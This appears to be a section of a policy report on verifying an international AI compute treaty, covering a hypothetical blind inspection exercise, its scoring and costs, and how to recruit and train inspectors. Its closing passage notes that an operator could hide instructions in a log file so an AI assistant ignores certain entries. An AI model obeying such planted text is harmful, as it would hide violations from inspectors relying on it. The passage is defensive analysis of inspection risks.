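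A test in Europe comes closer to an inspection because people other than the builders attack the system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes how the company is equipping two servers of eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to confirm where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's red team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not see beforehand. The partners agreed in advance to publish the results, including failures. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent.

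The testbed is already running, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, but neither company has reported results from it. Lucid concedes that 16 chips are far from a frontier cluster and that the system is not good enough for a treaty. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is building its own pilot, which re-runs samples of a rack's work. Milton, who runs Amodo, estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worked on such technology full time and that the world had spent less than £15 million on it. Milton would benefit from more funding, but the field would still be small even if the true figures were several times higher.

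The tabletop exercises on AI have dealt with other problems. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players had to respond when criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties, where about 40 people spent several days on plans and open problems.

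Nuclear experts have practiced with fictional treaties. Yanikömer's *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament* describes a day-and-a-half exercise in April 2025 in which players disarmed three fictional states under an invented treaty with its own verification organization. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a three-day workshop at which 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers simulated talks on verification. A data-center exercise could use the same format, with chips in place of warheads.

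Some outsiders already check real AI sites. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, discloses that the US Department of Commerce approved the firm as the security consultant for a chip deployment at KAUST, a Saudi university. Such work gives people experience of data centers, but it does not show how often they would miss a well-prepared deception, because nobody there hides anything to test them.

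### A worked example

The exercise described here is hypothetical. It combines elements of the precedents, but no organization has proposed it in this form. All its numbers are illustrative.

The host is a public research cluster with 1,024 chips in 128 servers. Thirty-four people take part: 12 inspectors, 10 hosts, six members of the control team and six evaluators. An imaginary agreement requires states to declare their AI chips and what the chips are doing. It also forbids training runs above 10²² FLOP. This is a hundredth of the lowest limit in the published proposals, so that a small cluster can break it in a couple of days. At the speed and utilization used earlier, 256 chips would do so in 48 hours:

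256 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 172,800 ≈ 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

Two weeks before the inspection, the hosts submit a confidential declaration with the serial number of every server, a map of the network and a log of all workloads. For the log, they could use the template in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which records the chip-hours, chip type, user, model, data and purpose of each job. Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional checks, auditors could keep the error in a company's totals to about 6 percent even if the company tried to cheat. An exercise like this could test that estimate.

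The control team then tosses a coin to decide whether the site complies. Everyone knows the odds, so inspectors cannot assume a violation, as they could in the nuclear exercises. The team plants the same five suspicious signs in either case and changes only their causes.

| What inspectors may notice | Guilty cause | Innocent cause | How they could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six servers have fresh labels | They are replicas, and the real ones are running elsewhere | Staff relabeled them after a repair | Switch them on and read the serial numbers stored in the chips |
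| A fiber cable is missing from the map | It leads to undeclared chips | It leads to an old backup store | Follow the cable and measure its traffic |
| 256 chips show the power rhythm of training, but the log lists customer requests | A forbidden training run | A permitted scientific simulation that someone logged under the wrong heading | Re-run samples of the work and question the user |
| Five hours are missing from the log | Someone deleted them | The logging server crashed | Compare electricity and cooling records |
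| A re-run job gives a different result | Someone falsified the record | Normal variation between runs | Repeat an honest job several times and see how much the results vary |

If the coin toss results in a violation, the controllers draw lots to choose which signs have a guilty cause, and the other signs have innocent causes. Honest mistakes in the declaration do not count as violations. The last innocent cause in the table is a real difficulty. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers, explains that chips can produce different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

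An alarm from remote monitoring starts the inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recommend automatic triggers of this kind because states often hesitate to accuse a country with powerful friends. The inspection then takes three days, a little less than the 84 hours that chemical inspectors would have for a challenge inspection:

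1. The hosts get 24 hours' notice. From then on, they may not delete any records, and observers watch the exits.
2. On the first morning, the two teams have two hours to agree on restrictions. The inspectors write any remaining disputes into their report.
3. In the afternoon, two pairs of inspectors open 50 randomly chosen servers. This gives them a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the six with fresh labels. At ten minutes per server, it takes just over four hours.
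4. On the second day, the inspectors trace cables, compare the log with the power records and choose jobs to re-run. The hosts learn which jobs only when they have to hand over the data.
5. The inspectors also interview staff. Only two of the hosts know the secret, and they have instructions to lie about it. The others may give wrong answers simply because they are confused, as in a real company.
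6. On the third day, the inspectors can make new requests until noon. They then draft their report, and the hosts get two hours to comment before the inspectors sign it.

The control team can add complications, such as a camera that freezes or a lawyer who closes a room to inspectors. It could also contaminate the reference recording for a power sensor, which Kimpson found can blind the software without warning. The control team should not help inspectors who search in the wrong place, because the organizers can repeat a three-day exercise that goes badly.

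### Scoring misses and false accusations

Evaluators compare the report with the sealed answers, sign by sign. They count a miss when the inspectors overlooked a guilty sign or accepted it as innocent, and a false accusation when the inspectors reported an innocent sign as a breach. If the inspectors condemn a guilty site because of a cable that really did lead to a backup store, the evaluators count one false accusation and at least one miss, even though the inspectors are right about the site.

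Inspectors may also report that they could not resolve a question, as the inspectors in Jülich did when they lost sight of an open container. Evaluators should count these answers separately, because otherwise a team could avoid every error by leaving every question unresolved.

Before learning the truth, each inspector also writes down the probability that the site broke the agreement. Evaluators can score these numbers with a rule that weather forecasters have long used:

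score = (p − x)²

Here p is the inspector's probability that there was a violation, and x is 1 if there was one and 0 if there was not. An inspector who is 80 percent sure of a violation scores 0.04 if there was one and 0.64 if there was not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. If a team's average over many exercises is 0.25 or higher, its inspections have not helped it do better than answering 50 percent every time.

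Even odds of a violation are useful for measuring both kinds of error, but they could make inspectors too suspicious at real sites. Suppose inspectors miss 5 percent of violations and accuse 5 percent of innocent sites. If half of all sites have violations, 95 percent of the inspectors' accusations are correct. If only 1 site in 100 has a violation, then among 1,000 sites they catch nine or ten of the ten violators and accuse about 50 of the 990 innocent sites, so about five out of six accusations are false. Inspectors therefore need to know how often they accuse innocent sites, and the organizers need to run many exercises without a violation to measure this.

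### Keeping weights, customer data and ideas secret

The hosts have three kinds of secrets: the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), their customers' data, and ideas, such as a training method or data mixture that works especially well.

Model weights are valuable, and those of the largest models take up several terabytes. No inspector could memorize that much data or copy it into a notebook, but a device with a hidden connection could be used to steal it. At one gigabit per second, transferring two terabytes would take about four and a half hours, well within a three-day visit. In the example, the hosts therefore provide all computers and storage, and the inspectors bring only simple instruments, which the hosts may take apart first. The inspectors then have to check that the hosts' computers show them genuine data, as in the warhead exercises.

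Ideas are harder to protect because an inspector can remember one and repeat it in a sentence. The hosts could let the inspectors run narrow checks on the data without seeing it. For example, re-running a job requires the model and the customer's request, but the inspectors only need to learn whether the results match. Harack and colleagues propose running such checks privately in a data center that both sides have verified, which they think could exist within a few years. In an exercise, a single server that both teams have examined could take its place.

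Some researchers consider such precautions unnecessary. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would let American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, question employees and read internal messages, code and logs. They argue that secrets leak anyway when employees change jobs and publish their research, and that spies and hackers get much of the rest. They are probably right that such inspectors would find more and depend less on unproven technology. But a company that loses some secrets still has reason to protect the others, and it may fear a commercial rival more than a foreign state.

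An exercise could provide data on this disagreement. The organizers would give inspectors restricted access in some runs and broad access in others, then compare how often the inspectors were wrong. If broad access hardly reduced the errors, the hosts could keep their secrets with little loss of accuracy. If it halved them, governments would know that restricting access doubled the inspectors' errors.

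The organizers can also measure leaks with invented secrets, the test suggested earlier for warhead exercises. Suppose the hosts invent 20 secrets, such as the size of a model or the name of a customer, and the inspectors choose from four possible answers for each. Guessing would produce about five correct answers on average, and 12 or more only about once in 1,000 exercises. An inspector who got 12 right would almost certainly have learned some of the secrets. The hosts could then find out which documents or conversations revealed them.

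### What is different from a nuclear exercise

Organizers of a data-center exercise can commit the actual violation, which is the most convenient difference from the nuclear exercise in Jordan. There, organizers had to add radioactive gas to samples because nobody could set off a nuclear bomb for practice. A forbidden training run can be carried out in full, with real heat, power use and network traffic, and it harms nobody. The 48-hour run in the example takes about 12,300 chip-hours, which costs around $37,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

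But digital evidence can disappear much faster than iodine-131, whose decay a state cannot hurry. An operator can stop a training run, delete the log and overwrite the chips' memory in minutes, even from another country. Traditional precautions do little to prevent this. For example, *Article X* of the draft AI treaty in If Anyone Builds It would let officials watch a site before a challenge inspection and search the people and vehicles that leave. This might stop someone from removing servers, but it would not alert officials to deleted files.

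*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the American research institute MIRI, describes a design in which inspectors draw random samples from records the operator has committed to in advance. To make tampering detectable in the exercise, the hosts could send the control team a digital fingerprint of the log every night. If someone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match its fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal an entry that was false from the beginning, so inspectors would still need independent evidence such as electricity bills.

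The low cost of repeating runs matters even more. Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 chip-hours for their 1,404 runs, an average of five minutes each, which comes to about $350 at $3 per chip-hour. An organizer could therefore give inspectors hundreds of recordings without saying which contain training, and most of the expense would be the inspectors' time. If the inspectors made no errors, they would need only 29 trials to rule out a miss rate above 10 percent on that one task, and the exercise would soon exceed that number.

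A small cluster can also represent part of a large one, since a server in a hall of 128 looks the same as one in a hall of 12,500. For some tasks, a small site may be the harder test. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one, partly because the chips have to exchange data. But they never used more than eight chips at once, so their results are weak evidence about training on thousands.

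Other problems appear only at full scale. Lucid calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem. The hardest parts are the number of monitoring devices and the need to make sure each one is installed correctly. Inspectors can follow every cable in a small hall within a day, but in a large data center they would have to check a sample of cables and could miss an important one.

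A research institute also cannot deceive inspectors as well as a state could, because it cannot forge chips, corrupt a supplier or train staff for years to tell a consistent lie. Milton thinks that attacking these systems realistically takes people with experience of cyber operations between states, and few of them would want to show their best methods to foreign inspectors. The error rates from an exercise would therefore be a lower limit on the error rates against a state, and a team that did well in the exercise could still fail in a real inspection.

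### From tabletop to full exercise

It would make sense to start with cheap exercises and to spend more only after learning as much as possible from them. The costs below are rough estimates based on $1,000 per person per day, $200,000 per year for permanent staff and $3 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Set-up | Rough cost | What it should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 30 people, 3 days | $200,000 | What hosts must declare, what they may refuse and who settles disputes |
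| Blind tests of single methods | 3 engineers, 16 chips, 4 months | $200,000 | How often each method, and the people using it, get the answer wrong |
| One-day rehearsal | 20 people at a small cluster | $300,000 | How long each task takes and which procedures break down |
| Full blind exercise | 34 people, 1,024 chips, 3 days | $1.4 million, then $600,000 per repeat | How often a whole team misses violations or accuses innocent sites |
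| International exercise | Teams from several states, at least 10,000 chips | $5–10 million | Whether the procedures work at scale and between rivals |

The rehearsal could start with a data center that is supposed to be switched off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to turn their data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check, because the technical tools are not ready. Checking that a building is cold and draws almost no power is simple, but the inspectors would still have to decide how much electricity an idle site may use and how to make sure that nobody turns it back on after they leave.

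Next, inspectors could check that a running site does only inference. Any training would then be a violation, which makes the results easy to score. States might enforce such a rule by limiting the speed of the links between chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and an exercise could test whether inspectors would find a hidden cable that bypasses them. Later exercises should cover rules that allow some training, which are harder to verify because inspectors would have to measure how much took place. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying only on inference checks, since some training could continue only if inspectors were able to verify these harder rules.

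The full exercise is expensive mainly because of its people:

| Item | First exercise | Each repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (6 people, half a year) | $600,000 | – |
| Participants (34 people, 10 working days) | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| Replicas and monitoring devices | $200,000 | – |
| Computing (256 chips, one week) | $129,000 | $129,000 |
| Travel | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| Total | about $1.4 million | about $600,000 |

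Twenty-nine exercises with a violation would cost about $17 million on these assumptions, slightly less than the single exercise in Jordan. Another 29 without a violation, to measure false accusations, would roughly double the cost. At one exercise every two weeks, all 58 would take a little over two years. The organizers would have to change the inspectors, the hosts and the planted signs regularly, or later teams would mostly learn one control team's habits.

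Chip time becomes expensive in the final stage. If an operator had to stop 10,000 chips for three days, it would lose about $2.2 million at the same price. The inspectors could reduce the loss by closing one hall at a time, but then the hosts could move work between halls. An exercise should test whether inspectors would notice.

### Objections to starting now

The first two stages need not wait for a treaty, because they would help negotiators write the rules. If inspectors cannot check a site in three days, governments should learn this before they sign a treaty that allows only three. There is good reason not to spend $10 million on an international exercise yet. Nobody knows what an AI treaty would require, or whether there will be one, so the exercise might prepare people for the wrong rules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect inspectors' procedures to need constant revision,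 because AI abilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

Governments have practiced verification before a treaty was in force. The United Kingdom held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets, according to Milton. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before either country had ratified the treaty limiting the size of such tests. Milton would like similar international experiments on AI in 2027. Panda and James McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that politics has hindered nuclear verification more than technology has. They still urge AI researchers to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between nuclear verification and AI experts.

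The skills could also be useful without a treaty. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the voluntary accord AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 includes independent audits. Auditors need practice with planted deceptions to learn how easily they can be fooled.

A more troubling objection is that exercises would teach people how to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari found that their software failed most often against an attacker who knew how it worked. They call this a disaster scenario, as if someone had stolen the software from the regulator. But *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* argues that inspectors should expect it. States that distrust each other would insist on examining any detector before they let it into their data centers, so both sides would know how it works. Only the timing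 of the measurements and the choice of samples could stay secret.

If so, hiding the methods would gain little. A government could also repeat Rahman and Tajdari's experiments privately for a few hundred dollars of computing, plus salaries. Inspectors would learn about a weakness only if someone on their side had looked for it too. The organizers should still be careful with details. They could announce at once that a method had failed but explain how it failed only after fixing it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

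Companies may refuse to take part. They would risk their secrets and lose computing time, and a failed exercise could embarrass them. But the first four stages do not need them. Lucid found a research institute willing to host its tests, and Milton suggests using Britain's national AI computers and the data centers in its AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for them. Organizers could also practice in a digital copy of a data center. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security is developing virtual inspections for nuclear sites, where access is just as hard to arrange, and plans a demonstration with international participants in 2028.

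For the last stage, organizers might ask a company to lend them a new data center just before it opens. At that point, the site has all its chips, cables and power but no customers and no valuable models. The company has to test the equipment at full load anyway, so some of the computing for the exercise would cost it nothing extra. Inspectors could practice counting and tracing cables at full scale without putting any model weights at risk. They would learn less about dealing with a nervous host, because the company would have little to hide.

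## Recruiting AI inspectors and keeping their skills current

A first exercise could borrow a dozen inspectors for two weeks, but a treaty with regular visits would need a few hundred people for years. Many of the people who know most about AI data centers work for the companies that inspectors would visit, and these companies can pay far more than an international organization. Published proposals cover what inspectors may do in more detail than who they would be. The staffing figures and training plans here are therefore inferences, mostly from nuclear and chemical inspections.

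### How many inspectors a treaty would need

Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centers, and five inspectors spend five days at each one four times a year. An inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, about as many as at the IAEA:

200 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 20,000 field days a year

20,000 ÷ 100 = 200 inspectors

If 200 inspectors each serve for seven years, the usual limit at the IAEA and the OPCW, the organization has to replace about 29 of them a year. The real number is a little higher because recruits first have to learn the job. With a six-month course like the IAEA's, someone who serves T years can inspect for only T − 0.5 of them. To keep 200 people in the field, the organization has to hire 200 ÷ (T − 0.5) a year.

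| Length of service | Recruits a year | Share of service spent on the first course |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 31 | 7 percent |
| 3 years | 80 | 17 percent |
| 2 years | 133 | 25 percent |

Whether five inspectors per visit are enough depends on the treaty's limit on AI training. In five eight-hour days, they have 200 working hours in total. At the site with 10,000 servers in the earlier example, a yearly check had to be able to detect 100 fakes if the limit was 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors open 75 random servers on each of the year's four visits, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake, provided they recognize it. Two people working together at ten minutes per server use 25 of the 200 hours on each visit. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors have to be able to detect ten fakes, so they must open 722 servers per visit, which takes 241 working hours. If the other work still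 takes 175 hours, the organization needs about 416 inspectors instead of 200.

Even then, inspectors would be at each site for only 20 days a year. Under their 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided such gaps by stationing inspectors permanently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Stationing thirty inspectors at each of 200 data centers would take 6,000 people, so a permanent presence is realistic only at a few of the largest sites.

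A roster alone could hardly cover this much routine work. If people with other jobs can each spare 15 days a year, enough for three visits, the organization needs 1,333 of them, and more if some don't come when called. Roster members also tend to forget inspection procedures, but full-time inspectors gradually lose touch with the technology. A mixed team could have four full-time inspectors to run the visit and one roster member who currently works in AI.

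| Arrangement | Full-time inspectors | People on the roster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing inspectorate | 200 | 0 | Technical knowledge ages |
| Roster | 0 | 1,333 | Little practice, uncertain availability |
| Mix | 160 | 267 | Roster members' employers may have interests of their own |

The mix looks best for AI, as long as full-time staff remain in charge of evidence and reports.

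### Inspectors and assessors

Most recruits would not have to be AI researchers. Harack and colleagues distinguish inspectors, who check buildings and hardware, from assessors, who judge code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility. They think a reasonable number of inspectors could check all of a data center's hardware once, then return for repairs, random checks and challenge inspections. Re-inspecting millions of chips at short intervals would be infeasible. They also think an inspector walking through a data center would be very unlikely to learn highly sensitive information with human senses alone. Assessors would see much more, so a treaty could require stricter vetting for them.

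The distinction also affects the budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000–3 million. Raising all 200 salaries from $130,000 to $500,000 would cost an extra $74 million a year. If 30 of the 200 were assessors with a machine learning background, raising only their salaries would cost an extra $11 million. But a large pay gap within a team could cause resentment, and international organizations usually have fixed pay scales.

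Low-tech skills would matter most at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that low-tech methods would probably be critical if states needed verification soon. The inspectorate might also need few specialist interviewers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), international interviews with data center staff serve mainly as spot checks on what national authorities report. Relying on those reports would require fewer international staff but offer little protection if the government itself were cheating.

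### What government AI institutes can offer

Government institutes that test AI models are an obvious source of assessors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that their international network could eventually lead to an agency that inspects data centers, beginning with trial audits of only the largest clusters.

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest of its kind, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Most of its job offers pay between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $195,000). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many employees gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". An inspectorate could appeal to the same sense of purpose, but people on a short tour would spend much of it in training.

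The institute also had to change how it hired. AI companies normally take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates hiring in the British civil service, therefore let the institute fill some posts without open competition. It approved classes of jobs in advance, required candidates to go through several technical and behavioral interviews, and monitored the results. An international inspectorate would find this harder to copy, because its member states would want to know why their own candidates could not apply.

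| Employer | Staff | Pay or budget |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders |
| EU AI Office, two enforcement units | 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027 | $55,000–120,000, with little tax |
| US testing center | No figure available | $10 million a year for the whole center |

The EU figures come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Transformer found that the office had recruited from Google and the British institute but had not yet hired a head for its safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives another count, of 40 people working on AI safety there. For the new posts, the European Commission (2026) is seeking lawyers, operations specialists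 and paralegals as well as engineers. An inspectorate would need a similar mix because its reports would have to withstand challenges from hostile governments.

An inspectorate of 200 would be about as large as the British institute's technical staff and the two EU units combined, and it could not recruit many people from them without badly weakening them. Those staff also have only part of the experience inspectors would need. According to The New York Times, the British institute has no regulatory power and its researchers are not told how companies train their leading models. The institute mentions "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so it may see more than the newspaper suggests. The EU office is closer to an inspectorate in that, since August 2026, it has been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to models.

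### Engineers, students and treaty inspectors

Data center technicians could probably learn inspection faster than diplomats could learn to recognize a fake server. Participants at the workshop Cankaya describes found the field short of both talent and money. Cankaya lists network engineers, cryptographers, hardware security specialists, independent hackers and treaty verification veterans among the people it needs. Many of them work outside the companies that train the largest models, so hiring them would create fewer conflicts of interest. But a chip designer may own shares in a manufacturer, and a technician may have installed the equipment the team is inspecting.

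Engineers who have worked on verification itself are much rarer. Milton, who estimated in August that there were about 15 in the world, also counted fewer than three research projects with more than five full-time staff. Most of the current training programs are for researchers:

- MIRI's *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* offered eight weeks in 2026, with detecting hidden training on monitored chips among the possible projects.
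- MATS's *Lucid Computing* describes a mentoring program in which participants design verification schemes and attack them, supervised by a company that builds such technology.
- ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists undergraduates working on distributed training and on checking what models do when they answer users.
- IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* starts with two weeks of training and meetings in Washington.

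People from these programs could later develop methods or become assessors, but a research project does not teach them how to question a nervous host or document a broken seal. Universities could help most by adding inspection practice to computer engineering courses, perhaps using their own clusters.

Existing treaty inspectors have the missing experience in sampling, keeping evidence secure and dealing with hosts who say no. They would not have to learn everything from scratch, since Krawec assessed how each of 24 tools used by the IAEA might apply to AI. Service limits force some of these inspectors to leave every year, so an AI inspectorate could hire them as team leaders without taking staff from the nuclear and chemical bodies. They would need months of training on computer hardware, as much as the engineers would need on inspections.

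### Conflicts of interest

People from AI companies know where computing might be hidden, but they may own shares in those companies, have friends there or want a future job there. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it might soon reach $900 billion. If an inspectorate required recruits to sell their shares, some would give up far more that way than by taking a lower salary. It could instead let them put the shares in a blind trust, but they would still know which company they had invested in.

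Inspectors' future jobs are harder to control. Rishi Sunak created the British institute as prime minister and later became an adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, from the committee that vetted such moves, acknowledges that Sunak had made numerous decisions in office that affected the AI sector. An inspector has less power than a prime minister but may know exactly how a new employer's rival stores its data.

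A reasonable rule might bar inspectors from inspecting their former employers for two years and, for a year after they leave the inspectorate, from joining any company they had inspected. The inspectorate could pay them during that year, since an unpaid restriction would discourage the engineers the inspectorate wants to recruit. With 29 people leaving annually on $130,000 each, this would cost at most $3.8 million a year, about 15 percent of the salary bill.

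Secondment, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, would bring current knowledge into a mixed inspectorate. It works better for universities than for AI companies, whose employees would return to a competitor of the firms they had inspected. The inspectorate should pay secondees itself and forbid their employers to recall or instruct them. Even government institutes are not always independent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American testing center was asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Other governments might doubt that a secondee from there was independent.

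Hosts might also suspect inspectors of spying. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, davefriedman argues that the monitoring in the "AI 2040" plan still requires states to trust that rivals will not use inspections to gather intelligence. The British institute recruits partly from intelligence agencies, and its interim director came from one. People with that background may be excellent at finding deception, but many hosts would refuse them as inspectors. They could instead train inspectors and play attackers in exercises.

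### Who chooses the team

Under the draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection. The inspectors come from the treaty's own agency, and both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve them. The agency keeps lists of approved inspectors, so the two states would not have to argue over individual inspectors during the 24 hours before access.

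Each veto leaves fewer inspectors to choose from. If two states independently reject 30 percent of 200 inspectors, 98 remain, which is enough for counting servers. But if each rejects half and only five people have a particular skill, there is a 24 percent chance that none of the five is acceptable to both. A state with something to hide would probably reject the best inspectors. The draft also leaves a gap when the Council proposes an inspection based on the agency's own analysis, because there is no requesting state to cast the second vote. The treaty could limit the number of rejections or give the second vote to the Council in such cases.

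The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, a limit that a majority of the Council can change. With teams of five working for five days, 20 inspections take 500 inspector-days, which five inspectors could cover by each spending 100 days a year in the field, so staffing is no reason for the cap. The cap protects states from harassment, but if intelligence pointed to 100 suspicious buildings in one country, inspectors would need five years to visit them all.

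Past treaties offer some guidance on whether inspectors should come from an international body. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in arms control agreements between 1959 and 2015.

| Type of agreement | Inspectors from another party | Inspectors from an international body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
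| Between two states | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Among several states | 20 | 18 | 38 |

International bodies account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms but nine of the 13 used for challenges. Chennery and colleagues infer that an inspector's credibility matters especially when states are adversaries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with the same data, add that a neutral organization's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

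These numbers show what states agreed to, not which inspectors found more violations. Challenges are also concentrated in agreements among several states, where international bodies are common anyway, and both analyses came out of a short research sprint in April 2026. Still, they suggest that an agreement between only the United States and China would probably have the two countries inspect each other. Each would then need its own trained inspectors, but Cankaya's workshop found essentially no community working on AI treaty verification in China.

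Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI companies and prepare a multilateral inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organization modeled on the OPCW, partly because of how it involves industry, and do not want to give the IAEA extra work. The two proposals are compatible if national inspectors use common procedures from the start, so that they could later move to the new organization.

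### States with little AI industry

Inspectors from countries without large AI companies could be essential in the most important disputes. If an AI treaty copied the test ban treaty's rule on nationality, no American or Chinese citizen could take part in an inspection when one of these governments accused the other. That would exclude much of the world's expertise, and other countries would have to supply the inspectors. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore already have AI institutes, according to The New York Times, but candidates could also come from countries without one. Technicians who run ordinary data centers for banks or phone companies already know about racks, cables, cooling and access logs.

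Current programs are hard for many of them to join. MIRI could not sponsor visas for its fellowship. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, according to its careers page, but the highest level of security vetting usually requires at least ten years of residence in the UK.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a team developing verification technology could work with less strict security clearances than the people building powerful AI, which would make international cooperation easier. The same reasoning could apply to inspectors who only count hardware.

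A paid traineeship like the IAEA's could prepare candidates who lack experience. If 10 of the 31 yearly recruits came through it, former trainees would make up about a third of the inspectorate after seven years. States with large AI companies might object that the program teaches their competitors. Limiting trainees to hardware checks at first would reduce that risk. But if they could never become assessors or team leaders, their governments could reasonably call the arrangement unfair.

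### Courses for skills that age at different speeds

Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect each AI cycle to last 6 to 24 months, which means between three and 14 cycles during a seven-year career. Retraining every inspector from the beginning each time would be impractical, and it would be unnecessary because some skills don't depend on the technology. An inspector who photographs a suspicious label, for example, needs to record the time, the place and who took the picture, whatever chip is inside the server. An inspectorate could therefore keep its core course stable and update the rest in short modules.

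| Training | Content | Length | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core course | Evidence, sampling, interviewing, inspectors' rights, safety | 6 months | Once, with a yearly test |
| Hardware module | New servers and chips, typical power use, known fakes | 3 days | With each common new generation |
| Methods module | How developers now train and run models, and what their logs look like | 2 days | Every year |
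| Tools module | New sensors and software, and ways to fool them | 2 days | When a tool changes |

An inspector who took all three modules in a year would spend seven days on them, two more than the British institute gives its staff for learning. The modules should include time with real equipment, because slides cannot teach someone how a genuine server feels or sounds.

After each hardware module, inspectors should have to recertify before they may approve that type of server. The test could mix 20 fakes with 20 genuine servers and allow at most two missed fakes. Someone who recognizes 95 percent of fakes would pass about 92 percent of the time, while someone who recognizes 80 percent would pass about 21 percent of the time. Someone who only guesses would almost never pass. A stricter test that required candidates to catch all of 29 fakes would fail more than three quarters of the inspectors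 who recognize 95 percent. Examiners should also count the genuine servers that a candidate calls fake, because otherwise a candidate could pass by calling every server fake.

Inspectors who fail could still trace cables or interview staff while they practice. The inspectorate would have to change the fakes regularly and keep them secret, since examinees talk to each other.

Someone also has to notice when a training module is out of date. A technology-watch unit of perhaps ten people could borrow new hardware from manufacturers, measure its speed and power use, and read research on new methods of training AI models. If chips doubled in speed, for example, the unit would warn that half as many missing servers could be enough to break the limit, so inspectors would have to open more servers. The unit could hire some researchers from the current fellowships and use roster members as advisers.

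National teams could begin this work before a treaty exists. Milton wants Britain's institute to set up a verification team, which would review existing projects, fund new groups and host joint experiments. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes Sandia for the work, an American national laboratory that already works on remote sensing and verification. Other states would probably want to repeat the measurements before accepting a threshold from the British team or Sandia.

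### AI tools as assistants

AI systems could help inspectors read logs, compare photographs of labels or learn about an unfamiliar server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes AI-assisted verification as underexplored. In principle, an AI could review a company's secret data and tell inspectors only whether the company follows the rules. But the AI would need to be capable and safe enough to do this, so inspectors would have to rely on the kind of system the treaty is supposed to control.

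If a company under inspection supplied the assistant, it might know the assistant's blind spots or influence its answers. Even a neutral supplier's model could be vulnerable to attack. The British institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and they got past the safeguards of one new chatbot in about six hours. An operator could hide instructions in a log file to make the assistant ignore certain entries. Using two models from different companies would help only if the same trick did not work on both.

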